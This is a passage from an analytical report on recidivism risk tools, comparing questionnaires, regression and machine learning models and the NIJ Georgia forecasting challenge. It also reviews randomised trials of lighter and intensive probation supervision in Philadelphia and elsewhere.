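Many agencies already score people with a points scale or a questionnaire, so they need to know what a newer model would add. A new model is often built from more records, more recent cases and local outcomes, any of which can raise accuracy without machine learning.

### Washington State: better records

Washington's Department of Corrections adopted the LSI-R, a questionnaire with 54 questions covering ten areas, in 1999. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2003), a study for the state legislature, tested it on 22,533 people who entered the community between January 1999 and June 2000, either from prison or on a sentence of supervision. The researchers counted convictions for new offences over the next two years.

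For new felonies, the LSI-R had an AUC of 0.66. The criminal history questions alone reached 0.67, so the other nine areas, as the questionnaire weights them, did nothing for the ranking. The institute then added readily available facts, mainly about earlier convictions, and used logistic regression to set the weights:

| Method | AUC, any felony | AUC, violent felony |
|---|---|---|
| LSI-R score alone | 0.66 | 0.66 |
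| LSI-R score plus new items, weighted for any felony | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| LSI-R score plus new items, weighted for violent felonies | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Selected LSI-R questions plus new items, weighted for any felony | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Selected LSI-R questions plus new items, weighted for violent felonies | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The new items and their weights raised the AUC for felonies by 0.11. Using only the useful LSI-R questions instead of the total score added another 0.01. For violent felonies, choosing weights to predict violence rather than any felony raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.77.

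These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the new equations, because the institute appears to have tested them on the same people whose records it used to set the weights. The LSI-R, which came from Canada, did not have this advantage. Staff were also new to the questionnaire, and the institute warned that their early scores might be less accurate than later ones.

In a later, fairer test, Robert Barnoski and Elizabeth Drake dropped the questionnaire and built a tool from 26 facts about a person's age, sex, and record of convictions, commitments and violations. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2007) reports that they set the weights on 308,423 placements in the community between 1986 and March 2000, and tested them on 51,648 placements from 2001 and 2002. The tool is a weighted sum of the 26 items, which leaves little room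 for overfitting to individual people. Its AUC fell only from 0.756 to 0.742 for any felony, and from 0.745 to 0.732 for violent felonies. The drop was much larger for Philadelphia's Model C, from 0.77 to 0.67, when it was applied to cases from another year.

Barnoski and Drake concluded that their tool was more accurate than the LSI-R, for which they cited AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. Those figures came from the earlier group, which was followed for two years instead of three, so the two tools were not tested on the same data. But the 2003 comparison, which used the same people for both methods, supports their conclusion.

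Machine learning added very little accuracy in a 2015 study by Zachary Hamilton and co-authors, as described by Ghasemi, Anvari and colleagues (2020) in *The Application of Machine Learning to a General Risk–Need Assessment Instrument*. Hamilton's team applied neural networks, random forests and logistic regression to data on 297,600 people in Washington. The methods performed about equally well, with AUCs between 0.732 and 0.762 depending on the outcome.

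In December 2017 the department moved from a tool based only on the past to the Washington ONE, which also covers needs that can change and which staff use to manage cases, according to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington Offender Needs Evaluation* (2021).

### The same answers, a different algorithm

Ghasemi and colleagues isolated the effect of the algorithm better in Ontario, because they compared machine learning with the ordinary score on the same data. They had 99,175 assessments made with the LS/CMI, which has 43 items that an assessor marks as present or absent. The ordinary score is the number of items present. The researchers trained three kinds of machine learning model on the 43 answers from a random half of the records and tested them on the other half. About 32% of the people returned to the corrections system with a new conviction.

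| Method | Share of forecasts right | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the items | 73.4% | 0.752 |
| One decision tree | 69.5% | 0.753 |
| Random forest | 73.6% | 0.753 |
| Support vector machine | 70.4% | 0.755 |

A support vector machine, which combines the items in complicated ways to find the boundary that best separates two groups, had the highest AUC. It put about three more pairs per thousand in the right order than simple addition did. In Washington, the gain from the new records was about 110 pairs per thousand. Two of the three algorithms also made more errors than the points scale in yes-or-no forecasts.

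Ghasemi and colleagues instead emphasise that among people with the same LS/CMI score, the algorithms' AUC was often around 0.6, against 0.5 for the questionnaire. The questionnaire's AUC within such a group is always 0.5 because everyone is tied. A model can use the pattern of answers to break the ties, but with 44 possible scores, only a few pairs in a hundred are tied, so there is almost no gain across the whole caseload. The gain might still be worth having at a cutoff, where an agency must choose among many people with the same score.

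The paper also gives AUCs of 0.72 and 0.70 for the questionnaire in the two groups of records that make up the data. The AUC of 0.75 for the combined records looks too high by comparison, so differences of a few thousandths deserve little weight.

### Contests between algorithms

Most other studies have compared algorithms using administrative records. In 2013 Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden tested logistic regression and ten other methods on the records of 20,000 people in Dutch databases. Ghasemi and colleagues report that the best method varied with the group and the outcome, and that the newer methods were generally no better than regression. The AUCs for any reoffending ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

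Minnesota's results favour machine learning a little more. Duwe and Kim (2017), in *Out With the Old and in With the New?*, compared 12 algorithms on people released from the state's prisons. Random forests reached an AUC of 0.781 for general reoffending, and two boosting methods came within 0.006 of that. But the newer methods were only modestly better, and the best method varied across ten combinations of sex and type of reoffending. An agency that chose a method because it did best in one of these comparisons could easily find that another did better on its own caseload.

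The gap is clearer when the older tool is a plain points table. *Sacrificing Accuracy for Transparency in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2016) compared Burgess's method with machine learning models on 40,740 releases in Minnesota. Burgess's method ranked people less accurately than the best learned model, made more errors and gave probabilities further from the actual rates. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the results favours machine learning, though probably not by much with so many cases. Unweighted points did about as well as machine learning in Ontario, perhaps because the LS/CMI's designers had already selected items that research linked to crime, and an interviewer had already interpreted the person's circumstances.

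In small samples, newer methods have predicted no better than older ones, and sometimes worse. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a study of 756 men convicted of a first sexual offence, in which decision trees had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.73 and logistic regression had 0.75. In another study, of 1,225 British prisoners, a neural network's advantage was too small for the researchers to recommend it.

### The Georgia forecasting challenge

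In 2021 the National Institute of Justice held a public contest to forecast arrests among people on parole in Georgia. The first round had 57 entries. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and the results.

The records covered 25,835 people released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. The institute gave entrants the full records of 18,028 people, including whether and when each was arrested again for a felony or misdemeanour within three years. It withheld the outcomes for the other 7,807. To protect identities, it grouped ages into bands, merged areas and left out everyone the state had not recorded as Black or white.

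Entrants forecast one year at a time:

1. In the first round, they gave each person a probability of arrest in the first year after release, using facts known at the start of parole.
2. The institute then removed everyone with a first-year arrest and added information about supervision, such as drug tests and employment. Entrants forecast the second year for those who remained.
3. After removing people with a second-year arrest, it asked for forecasts of the third year.

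### Calculating the Brier score

The institute judged accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose 20 people are on parole and police arrest six of them. A forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance of arrest scores 0.25, because every gap is 0.5. A forecaster who gives everyone 30%, the actual arrest rate, scores (6 × 0.7² + 14 × 0.3²) ÷ 20 = 0.21.

Now suppose the forecaster can divide the 20 people into two groups of ten. The forecast is a 50% chance of arrest for each person in the first group, where five are arrested, and 10% for each person in the second, where one is arrested. The first group contributes 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, and the second contributes 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. The score is 3.4 ÷ 20 = 0.17.

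Unlike the AUC, the Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their ranking. If the forecaster had said 80% and 40% for the same two groups, the ranking and the AUC would be unchanged, but the Brier score would be 0.26, worse than forecasting 50% for everyone. Replacing the outdated percentages with the groups' actual rates would return the score to 0.17. Statisticians call this recalibration, which requires data on recent outcomes but no new algorithm.

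In Ontario, 30% of the people whom the LS/CMI rated medium risk were reconvicted in a group followed for about three years, compared with 42% in an earlier group followed for four and a half. The questionnaire ranked people about equally well in both groups, but a reconviction rate taken from one would have been wrong for the other.

### How far the winners beat simple baselines

White and colleagues compared the winning entries with simple rules. One gave everybody the average arrest rate in the training data. Others used the average for people of the same age band, race or sex, or a combination of these. The scores for men, who made up 88% of the people in the first-round test, were:

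| Forecast for men | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Average arrest rate for everyone | 0.2148 | 0.1879 | 0.1641 |
| Best rule based on age, race and sex | 0.2100 | 0.1865 | 0.1616 |
| Small team in fourth place | 0.1922 | 0.1685 | 0.1534 |
| Best entry | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1463 |
| Best entry's reduction in error from the best rule | 9.5% | 17.3% | 9.5% |

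The 50% forecast is a poor benchmark. The best entry's error is 24% lower than that of the 50% forecast in the first year and 41% lower in the third, but the gap grows mostly because arrests became rarer. In the third year, forecasting the average arrest rate for everyone is enough to remove 34% of the error.

The example with 20 people helps show what a reduction of 9.5% means. There, each group's rate was 20 percentage points from the average, and separating the groups lowered the score by 0.2² = 0.04. About 31% of the men in the test data had an arrest in the first year. By the same arithmetic, and assuming well-calibrated forecasts, the best entry did as well as someone who could split these men into two halves with arrest rates of 47% and 15%. The equivalent rates are 38% and 24% for the best rule based on age, race and sex, and 46% and 16% for the small team in fourth place.

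Using the records therefore made forecasts considerably more accurate, while the first-place entry and one that won a lesser prize differed by about one percentage point.

The published first-year scores for women seem to contain a mistake. About 21.9% of the 950 women in the test data were arrested. Forecasting 20.6% for each of them, the women's rate in the training data, would score 0.171. White and colleagues give 0.193, exactly midway between 0.171 and the men's score for the same rule. The winning score of 0.172 is probably also an average of men's and women's scores, since otherwise the best entry would have done slightly worse than forecasting 20.6% for every woman. In the second and third years, the women's figures match the arrest rates, and the best entries reduced the error by 18% and 11%.

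### Information from the future

The large gain in the second year calls for caution because the supervision data that the institute added after the first round were averages over all three years of parole. Forecasts of second-year arrests could therefore draw on employment and drug tests from the third year. A man who is arrested in month 14 and then held in jail will have worked fewer days, so his employment figure partly reveals the outcome.

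White, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, acknowledge that some variables may have been indirectly linked to the outcome and may matter less in practice. Seven of the eight winning reports that listed important variables for the second year ranked the share of days employed among the top five. One team, IdleSpeculation, tried to recover the numbers behind the averages and found that the denominator of "jobs per year" was an important predictor. That denominator is presumably the time a person spent under supervision, which an arrest can cut short.

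No officer could have had this information when making the forecast. The first-year result is the best guide to what a department could achieve at intake, but it too comes from a random split of people released in the same three years.

The institute also did not compare the winners with Georgia's existing risk score, which is the comparison that matters most to an agency that already has a tool. Entrants could use that score as a predictor, and four of the ten winning reports on the first year ranked it among their top five variables. The institute compared the winners only with averages by age, race and sex, so the 9.5% is a gain over those averages. The gain over Georgia's own score was probably smaller.

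### The fairness penalty

A separate set of prizes combined accuracy with a measure of racial fairness. The institute turned every probability of at least 50% into a forecast of arrest. It then calculated the rate of needless flags, or false positives, for Black and for white people. The combined score was:

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − the difference between the two false positive rates)

The institute chose false positives because needless supervision can harm people and takes resources from others.

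The penalty was large compared with the differences in accuracy. Fifty of the 57 first-year entries for men received one, and it averaged 0.018. An entry with the best Brier score and an average penalty would have scored 0.810 × 0.982 = 0.795. The best rule based on age, race and sex scored 0.790. It used race directly but received no penalty, because none of its probabilities reached 50% and it therefore had no false positives among people of either race.

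An entrant could exploit this by lowering forecasts slightly above the cutoff. Forecasting just under 50% for someone whose true risk is 60% adds 0.01 to the expected squared error for that person. If one person in ten needs such a change, the Brier score rises by 0.001, much less than the average penalty. Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, reports that his team deliberately biased its predictions to meet the fairness constraint and still won an overall accuracy prize in the second round. Circo and Wheeler (2025), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, have since published the solution in a form others can check.

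A small penalty at a 50% cutoff is weak evidence of fairness at the cutoff an agency would use. If a department closely supervised everyone with a forecast risk above 30%, the false positive rates for Black and white people could differ widely even for an entry with no penalty.

### Did the complicated models earn their keep?

Of the 25 winners' reports in the synthesis, 17 described some form of decision trees, ten described neural networks and seven described regression. Seventeen teams combined several methods. White and colleagues conclude that simpler models did practically as well as complicated ones, and advise agencies to prefer models they can explain.

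The first-year figures support this. The small team in fourth place achieved 89% of the best entry's gain over the best demographic rule. In the second year, it achieved only 56%. The synthesis treats this gap as too small to matter in practice, which is harder to defend when the gap is almost half of the best entry's gain. However, the leaked information, which an agency could not use, may have caused much of the gap.

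The synthesis also covers only prize-winning entries, so it cannot show how often each method fails, though it does show that several can succeed when skilled people use them.

### When flexibility helps

Richard Berk and Justin Bleich called the conclusions of the Dutch study premature in 2013. They argued that the result depends on how complicated the boundary is between people who reoffend and people who do not. Most methods will find a simple boundary, but a flexible method can do much better when the boundary is complicated. A flexible method can also take account of how serious different errors are while it is being built. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and others have argued instead that, for criminal records, short scores that anyone can read do about as well as complicated models, so secrecy and complexity bring no benefit.

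Both can be right, because they are describing different data. An invented example shows what a complicated boundary looks like. Take four groups of 100 people:

| | No drug problem | Drug problem |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25: share who reoffend | 30% | 30% |
| 25 or over: share who reoffend | 10% | 50% |

In this example, a drug problem makes no difference to the reoffending rate of younger people but a large difference to that of older people, which statisticians call an interaction. Both age groups reoffend at 30% overall, so a Burgess table would give no point for age. It would give one point for a drug problem, and its AUC would be 0.62. A decision tree can split by age and then by drug problem, which raises the AUC to 0.68. But a designer who knew of the pattern could get the same result from a points scale by adding items for the combinations of age and drug problem.

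Interactions this strong seem uncommon in agencies' records. If the 43 Ontario answers had contained many, the random forest should have found them with about 50,000 cases to learn from. Most items in such tools shift risk in the same direction for nearly everyone, so adding up their scores works well. Flexible methods can help more when predictors are finely measured, such as exact age or days since the last violent charge, and their effects rise and fall unevenly.

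Sample size also matters, and for a rare outcome the relevant size is the number of people who had it. Philadelphia's murder model was based on 322 homicide cases, and dividing them by age, criminal record and neighbourhood soon leaves groups too small for reliable estimates. Flexible models therefore have the fewest cases to learn from when forecasting rare crimes, which are the crimes agencies most want to forecast better.

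If missing a reoffender is *c* times as bad as flagging someone needlessly, the best rule is to flag anyone whose probability of reoffending exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *c*). When *c* is 5, the cutoff is about 17%. Any method that produces sound probabilities can follow this rule, including logistic regression, so the need to weight the two errors differently is a weaker reason to use machine learning than it first appears. Building the weights into the model helps when the probabilities are unsound near the cutoff, as they may be if a regression fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

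Berk and Bleich's concern about the unequal consequences of forecasting errors, however, exposes a weakness in the comparisons. The Ontario accuracy figures use a 50% cutoff, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious, and an AUC averages over every possible cutoff. A department that can closely supervise 15% of its caseload needs to know how many future violent offenders each method places in the top 15%, and that number can differ between two methods with the same AUC.

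Readability is valuable apart from any effect on accuracy. A person on probation can check a short score for a wrong date or somebody else's conviction, an officer can explain it, and readers can object to the factors it counts. Ghasemi and colleagues mention a model built on 258,248 people in Texas in which the number of tattoos was one of the strongest predictors.

### Testing what a new model would add

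An agency can find out where its own gain would come from by testing four forecasts on the same people:

1. The existing tool, with the reoffending rates in its manual.
2. The existing tool, with rates recalculated from recent local cases.
3. A regression or short points scale that uses all the records the agency holds.
4. A flexible model that uses those same records.

Comparing the second forecast with the first shows the value of recalibration, which affects the Brier score but not the AUC. The third forecast shows what better records and local weights add, and the fourth shows what the algorithm adds. In Washington, almost all the improvement in ranking came with the third forecast. GPT-5's success with parole hearings, which Laqueur and Copus described in 2026, also depended on material that the older models lacked.

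The test needs later cases and must keep each person's cases together, because a careless split favours the fourth forecast most.

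## Randomised trials of lighter and heavier supervision

An agency with an accurate forecast knows which clients are likely to reoffend, but not whether seeing them more often would prevent it or whether seeing the others less often would do harm. In *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010) compare the problem to medicine, where evidence that a diagnosis is correct does not show that the prescribed treatment works. They argue that an agency has to test each kind of supervision at the risk level it is meant for, against the uniform supervision it would replace. Arrests had fallen among New York City's low-risk clients, who report at kiosks, but the city had no comparison group to show why.

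In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different kinds of supervision at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Philadelphia's probation department has taken part in such trials with people at both ends of the risk scale.

### Fewer visits for people forecast low risk

The first Philadelphia trial ran from October 2007 to September 2008, before the department began to base supervision on forecasts. It used a random forest adapted from the murder model to predict whether each person would be charged with a serious crime (as defined in the later models) within two years of the start of the case. The model classed a person as low risk if more than half of its trees predicted no such charge.

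The researchers began with 7,830 people under supervision in the west and northeast of the city, of whom the model rated 2,859 as low risk. They excluded those who were about to finish their sentences, belonged to specialised units, or faced a possible violation because of a new arrest. They randomly assigned the remaining 1,559 people, 800 to lighter supervision and 759 to the usual kind.

The people rated low risk had on average 21 earlier charges and 144 days in the city's jails, and 29% had been charged with a serious crime. But their average age was 41, and they had typically faced their first adult charge at 29, four years later than the department's average client.

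Two officers each took on about 400 of the low-risk clients. They scheduled one office visit and one telephone call every six months, ordered drug tests only if a court required them, and sought an arrest warrant only after six months without contact. The policy for usual supervision was one office visit a month, so the trial was meant to compare two visits a year with twelve. In practice, clients saw their officers 4.5 times a year under usual supervision and 2.4 times under lighter supervision, so the trial tested a cut of about half from an already low level of contact. Caseloads averaged 323 for the officers giving lighter supervision and 135 for the others.

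In the department's own evaluation, *The APPD Randomized Controlled Trial in Low Risk Supervision*, Ahlman and Kurtz (2008) counted office contacts differently, stopping at a person's first new arrest. They found 2.4 contacts every three months under usual supervision and 1.0 under lighter supervision. By either count, the lighter group had roughly half as much contact as the usual group, or less.

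The outcomes after one year were:

| | Lighter supervision (800) | Usual supervision (759) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 16.0% | 15.0% | .593 |
| Serious crime | 1.6% | 3.0% | .067 |
| Violent crime, including minor | 2.5% | 4.0% | .106 |
| Property crime | 5.5% | 6.7% | .316 |
| Drug crime | 6.4% | 6.3% | .967 |
| Any time in a city jail | 15.0% | 16.5% | .426 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the type of supervision had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below .05, and none of these results meets that threshold. The group under lighter supervision also had slightly fewer charges per person (0.87 against 1.06), but chance could also explain that difference.

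Ahlman and Kurtz found one significant difference between the groups, which was that the department issued absconding warrants for 7.6% of the lighter-supervision group and 11.7% of the other. The lighter supervision itself explains some of that gap, because people with fewer appointments have fewer to miss and the lighter group's officers waited six months before seeking a warrant. Officers also sent 15% of the lighter group for a drug test, compared with 38% of the other group.

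### How much harm the trial leaves possible

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a department planning to move thousands of people to lighter supervision needs to know how bad it could be. Barnes and colleagues do not give a confidence interval for their main result, but readers can calculate one from their figures.

The lighter group's rate of new charges was 1.0 percentage point higher. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 800 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 759), or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from −2.6 to +4.6 points. For every 1,000 such people moved to lighter supervision for a year, the result is compatible with anything from 26 fewer to 46 more facing a new charge. About 150 would face one under usual supervision, so the upper end is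 an increase of nearly a third.

The interval for serious crime is more reassuring. It runs from −2.9 to +0.1 percentage points, so at worst about one more person in 1,000 would face a serious charge under lighter supervision. But this estimate rests on roughly 36 people with serious charges, 13 in the lighter group and 23 in the other, and it would change if police or prosecutors had decided a few cases differently. The result also doesn't show that lighter supervision prevents serious crime, since chance often produces one fairly large difference among several outcomes.

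Barnes and colleagues defend the size of their sample with a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a trial is to detect an effect of a given size. Their trial had a 97.6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which a common scale classes as "small", and an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.142. They add that confirming the difference they found in the number of new charges would have taken 14,843 people, and confirming the difference in days spent in jail would have taken more than 600,000. They consider their sample almost ideal for detecting important differences without picking up trivial ones.

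That scale makes the undetected effects sound smaller than they are. When 15% of people face a new charge, an effect of 0.142, which the scale rates as less than "small", is an increase of a third, to about 20%. A "small" effect of 0.2 is an increase to about 22%. Charges for serious crimes are rarer, and the trial could reliably detect only a near doubling of them.

Ruling out a smaller increase takes a much larger trial. Suppose a department would accept lighter supervision only if it were confident that the share of people facing a new charge would rise by no more than two percentage points. If lighter supervision made no difference to that share, a trial would need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than two points.

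In their discussion of lighter supervision, Barnes and colleagues write only that "there is no evidence that it is unsafe". Ahlman and Kurtz conclude that large caseloads clearly do not increase the risk of arrest, but a sample of 1,559 people is too small to establish that.

### A longer follow-up and a second method

In 2012 members of the research team published results for 18 months instead of 12, with additional data on drug tests, violations and absconding. They again found no increase in how many people reoffended or how often. The extra six months make a delayed effect less likely, but the sample was no larger, and more of it had left supervision by then. Only 36% of the lighter group had spent the full first year with one of the two low-risk officers, mostly because sentences ended. The group's average time with those officers was about seven months.

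Researchers also used the department's trial to check another method, regression discontinuity, which applies where a score decides who gets a treatment. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so if their outcomes differ by more than the general trend in scores would predict, the treatment is the likely reason. In Philadelphia, the cutoff came from the forecast, and only people with more than half of their votes for low risk could get lighter supervision. Berk, Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *When Second Best Is Good Enough*, found that this method and the randomised trial gave effectively identical results.

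The agreement does not amount to a second trial, because the setting and much of the data were the same. It matters more for other agencies, since those that already assign supervision by score can use existing records to estimate the effect at their own cutoffs, without persuading judges and officers to accept random assignment.

### Who took part

Kuchibhotla and Berk later described the trial's participants as people "just beginning their probation sentence" whom the algorithm forecast to be "arrest-free", but neither description matches the trial report.

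The researchers drew their sample from everyone under supervision in the two regions in July 2007, and some participants had been reporting for more than a year. Barnes and colleagues note that the result applies best to people who have already had at least two months of ordinary supervision, and perhaps less well to people who start with two visits a year. The screening also removed 320 people with a possible violation after a new arrest, so the trial excluded some people who had already done badly under supervision. The trial did not test assigning people to light supervision on their first day, as Philadelphia later did.

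The forecast was only that participants would commit no serious crime. About 15% of them were arrested within the year, and Ahlman and Kurtz report that the main charge was a drug offence for 35% of those arrested, shoplifting for 18% and prostitution for 11%. The trial therefore supports lighter supervision even for some people who are quite likely to be arrested for something minor. Philadelphia's later models count people as low-risk only if they are forecast to face no new charge. The two groups must overlap a good deal, but nobody has repeated the trial with the newer definition.

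The lighter group also included people who hardly experienced lighter supervision, which tends to hide any effect. After random assignment, the researchers discovered that 142 of the group's 800 people were ineligible, for instance because a court had ordered drug treatment that needed close monitoring. These people stayed under usual supervision or soon returned to it. The researchers rightly kept counting them in the lighter group, because removing people after assignment can make the two groups less comparable. But if lighter supervision did raise reoffending, including them would make the increase look smaller.

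Only two officers delivered the lighter supervision, so their skill might have made up for the missing visits. Barnes and colleagues think this unlikely because the meetings were short and followed a checklist.

### Weekly visits for men forecast high risk

Philadelphia's department reorganised after the first trial, and Kuchibhotla and Berk write that it used the officer time it saved for closer supervision of people forecast to reoffend. At the trial's caseloads, 1,000 low-risk people need 7.4 officers under usual supervision and 3.1 under the lighter kind. With the 4.3 officers saved, a department could move about 340 high-risk people from ordinary caseloads of 135 to caseloads of 50. The second trial tested whether closer supervision of high-risk people reduces crime.

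In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision* (2017), Jordan Hyatt and Geoffrey Barnes report on 832 men whom the department's forecasting model had newly classified as high risk. Between May 2010 and April 2011, 447 of the men were randomly assigned to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary probation.

According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, intensive supervision required the men to meet their officer at the office every week and take a drug test every month. Officers were to have no more than 50 cases, which left time for monthly home visits. A "zero-tolerance" policy applied to broken rules. Neither the men nor their officers knew they were part of an experiment.

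After a year, the results were:

| | Intensive supervision (447) | Ordinary probation (385) |
|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Absconded at least once | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| Hearing for breaking supervision rules | 29% | 12.4% |
| In a city jail at least once | 67.6% | 55.3% |

The difference in new charges could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Hyatt and Barnes also found no difference for any individual type of crime. The time to first arrest was almost identical in the two groups, although they had expected that closer supervision might at least help officers detect crime sooner.

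Here too the confidence interval is wide. The share of men charged could be anywhere from 7.8 percentage points lower under intensive supervision to 5.6 points higher. The largest reduction in that range, almost a fifth, would be worth having, but an agency would have to weigh it against the certain drawbacks. For every 100 men under intensive supervision, about 17 more had a violation hearing and 12 more spent time in jail.

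Some of the increase in absconding comes from how the department defined it. A man counted as a potential absconder after he missed two scheduled contacts in a row without an excuse, which takes a fortnight with weekly appointments but two months with monthly ones. The increase in jail stays is harder to attribute to a definition, and it complicates the comparison of new charges. If the intensive group spent more days locked up, its members had fewer days to commit crimes in the city, so they could have offended at a higher rate while free and still had the same number of new charges.

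The trial tested visits, drug tests, small caseloads and zero tolerance together, so it cannot show which of them led to more men being jailed. An agency that kept the weekly visits but dropped zero tolerance might get a different result.

CrimeSolutions rates intensive supervision in Philadelphia "Ineffective" and the lighter programme "Promising", although neither detectably changed the rate of new charges. The ratings differ because the programmes had different aims. Intensive supervision was supposed to reduce crime and did not, while lighter supervision was supposed to save staff time without increasing crime, and there was no sign of an increase.

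Under usual supervision in the two trials, 15.0% of the low-risk group and 41.6% of the high-risk men faced a new charge within a year. The groups differed in sex, age and time already served under supervision, and the researchers used different versions of the model, but the forecasts clearly separated people with different risks of a new charge. Changing how often officers saw them made no detectable difference to either percentage.

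### Adding therapy to supervision

Another Philadelphia trial assigned some high-risk men under supervision to a course of cognitive-behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change the habits of thought that lead to harmful behaviour. *The Impact of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy on the Recidivism of High Risk Probationers* (Hyatt, 2013) evaluated the course, called Life Skills, which was designed for these men. After 12 months, 33.9% of the men assigned to the course had a new charge, compared with 40.5% of the control group (p = .041).

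The 6.6-point reduction is larger than any change, up or down, in the two trials of visit frequency, but it is barely statistically significant and was one of many outcomes measured. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from near zero to about 13 points. The improvement was in non-violent crime, but the department had chosen these men for their risk of serious violence, so the course may have helped with a different problem from the one forecast.

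Many of the men assigned to the course did not take it. Hyatt estimated that assignment reduced the share committing non-violent crimes by 7.5%, and that the course itself reduced it by 18.8% among those who took part. The second estimate uses a method called instrumental variables, which in its simplest form divides the effect of assignment by the difference in attendance that assignment caused. If both figures are percentage points, only about 40% of the assigned men took the course. Compliance was also low in a British trial of Citizenship, a structured programme of probation supervision. EGAP's *Reducing Reconvictions Among Released Prisoners* reports that only 38% of the people assigned to the programme complied with it.

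The control group's 40.5% matches the rate for men under intensive supervision in the 2017 paper, and the two groups were probably the same men. If so, Hyatt's trial measured what therapy adds to intensive supervision. It would not show whether therapy works as well under ordinary supervision, which would be cheaper and might avoid the extra jail stays.

### Can close supervision make low-risk people worse?

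Several theories predict that supervision could increase crime. Barnes and colleagues describe clients travelling across the city to one central office, then waiting for hours with only other people on probation for company, all for a short meeting. Someone can lose a job because of the trip. Clients can also meet people who are a bad influence while they wait, although these people are less likely to influence a 41-year-old than a teenager. Deterrence theory instead predicts that people who expect less scrutiny will commit more crime.

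The evidence for the often-repeated claim that close supervision harms low-risk people is weak. Barnes and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Billie Erwin in Georgia, which matched people in an intensive programme with similar people on regular probation. Five of the twelve low-risk people in the intensive programme (42%) were arrested again, compared with 27% of those on regular probation. With so few people, the true rate for the intensive programme could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. If one fewer person had been arrested, the observed rate would have been 33%.

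Hanley's larger 2006 study used 1,100 cases from intensive supervision programmes across the United States. Low-risk people did worse under intensive supervision, though not significantly. High-risk people had fewer arrests when they received more contacts. That may be partly because people who are arrested early have less time to build up contacts with their officer.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of intensive probation for young people in Los Angeles by Karen Hennigan and co-authors, which Doleac and LaForest (2022) describe in *Community Supervision & Public Safety*. Low-risk participants under 15 did notably worse on intensive probation than similar participants did on standard probation, while the type of supervision made no difference for anyone else. An effect found in one subgroup needs to be replicated before an agency can rely on it, and this one concerns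 children, not adults.

Philadelphia's first trial does not clearly support either conclusion. Participants who had fewer visits had a lower rate of serious charges but a slightly higher rate of charges overall. A trial of much closer supervision for low-risk adults would settle the question, but Barnes and colleagues doubt it would be ethical, because existing evidence gives some reason to expect harm and no reason to expect a benefit.

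### Trials in other places

Philadelphia's results fit those from elsewhere. Doleac and LaForest, both economists, reviewed randomised trials and natural experiments, which are situations where a rule or accident sorts similar people into different treatments. The trials that changed how closely officers supervised people include:

- Intensive supervision at several sites across the United States, by Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner (1993). It had no effect on new arrests but sent more people to jail or prison for breaking rules.
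- An individually planned, programme-based form of juvenile probation in California (2005), with no effect compared with standard probation.
- Different frequencies of drug testing for young, high-risk parolees in California (2002). More tests did not change the overall arrest rate significantly, but people who had more tests had more arrests for violence.
- Day reporting centres in New Jersey (2013), where people on parole spent their weekdays. Their outcomes were about the same as under ordinary parole.

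Doleac and LaForest conclude that most agencies could reduce their requirements without harming public safety. That conclusion is too strong if it rests only on differences that were not statistically significant. Even the Philadelphia trial, one of the larger ones, could not rule out an increase of almost a third in new charges. But if close supervision prevented a substantial share of crime, so many separate trials would probably have detected it. By contrast, trials have repeatedly found that close supervision increases jailing for broken rules.

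The natural experiments had more varied results. In Washington State, Georgios Georgiou compared people on either side of two risk-score cutoffs and found that a higher supervision level had no effect at either. Michael LaForest, one of the review's authors, used the same method on people on parole in Pennsylvania, where the levels are a meeting every three months, every month or twice a month. Near the boundary between the upper two levels, people with monthly meetings returned to prison less often than those with two a month. Near the boundary between the lower two, people with monthly meetings also did better than those with one every three months.

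LaForest's second result suggests that less supervision is not always better. It compares people on either side of the kind of boundary that a risk forecast creates, and lighter supervision led to worse outcomes. The result concerns parole, not probation, and it counts returns to prison, which can follow from broken rules as well as new crimes.

Other research has compared supervision with no supervision. *The effectiveness of probation supervision towards reducing reoffending* combined 13 studies from four countries, published between 2006 and 2016, and found less reoffending among people who had some type of supervision. The paper advises caution about this result because the studies differed so much. Even if the first few meetings reduce reoffending, doubling their number might not reduce it further.

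*Does Reducing Supervision for Low-risk Probationers Jeopardize Community Safety?* found that low-risk probationers on special caseloads were less likely to have their probation revoked than those on regular caseloads. There is no sign that they were assigned at random, and officers who see clients less often see fewer violations to report.

### Evidence that smaller caseloads can help

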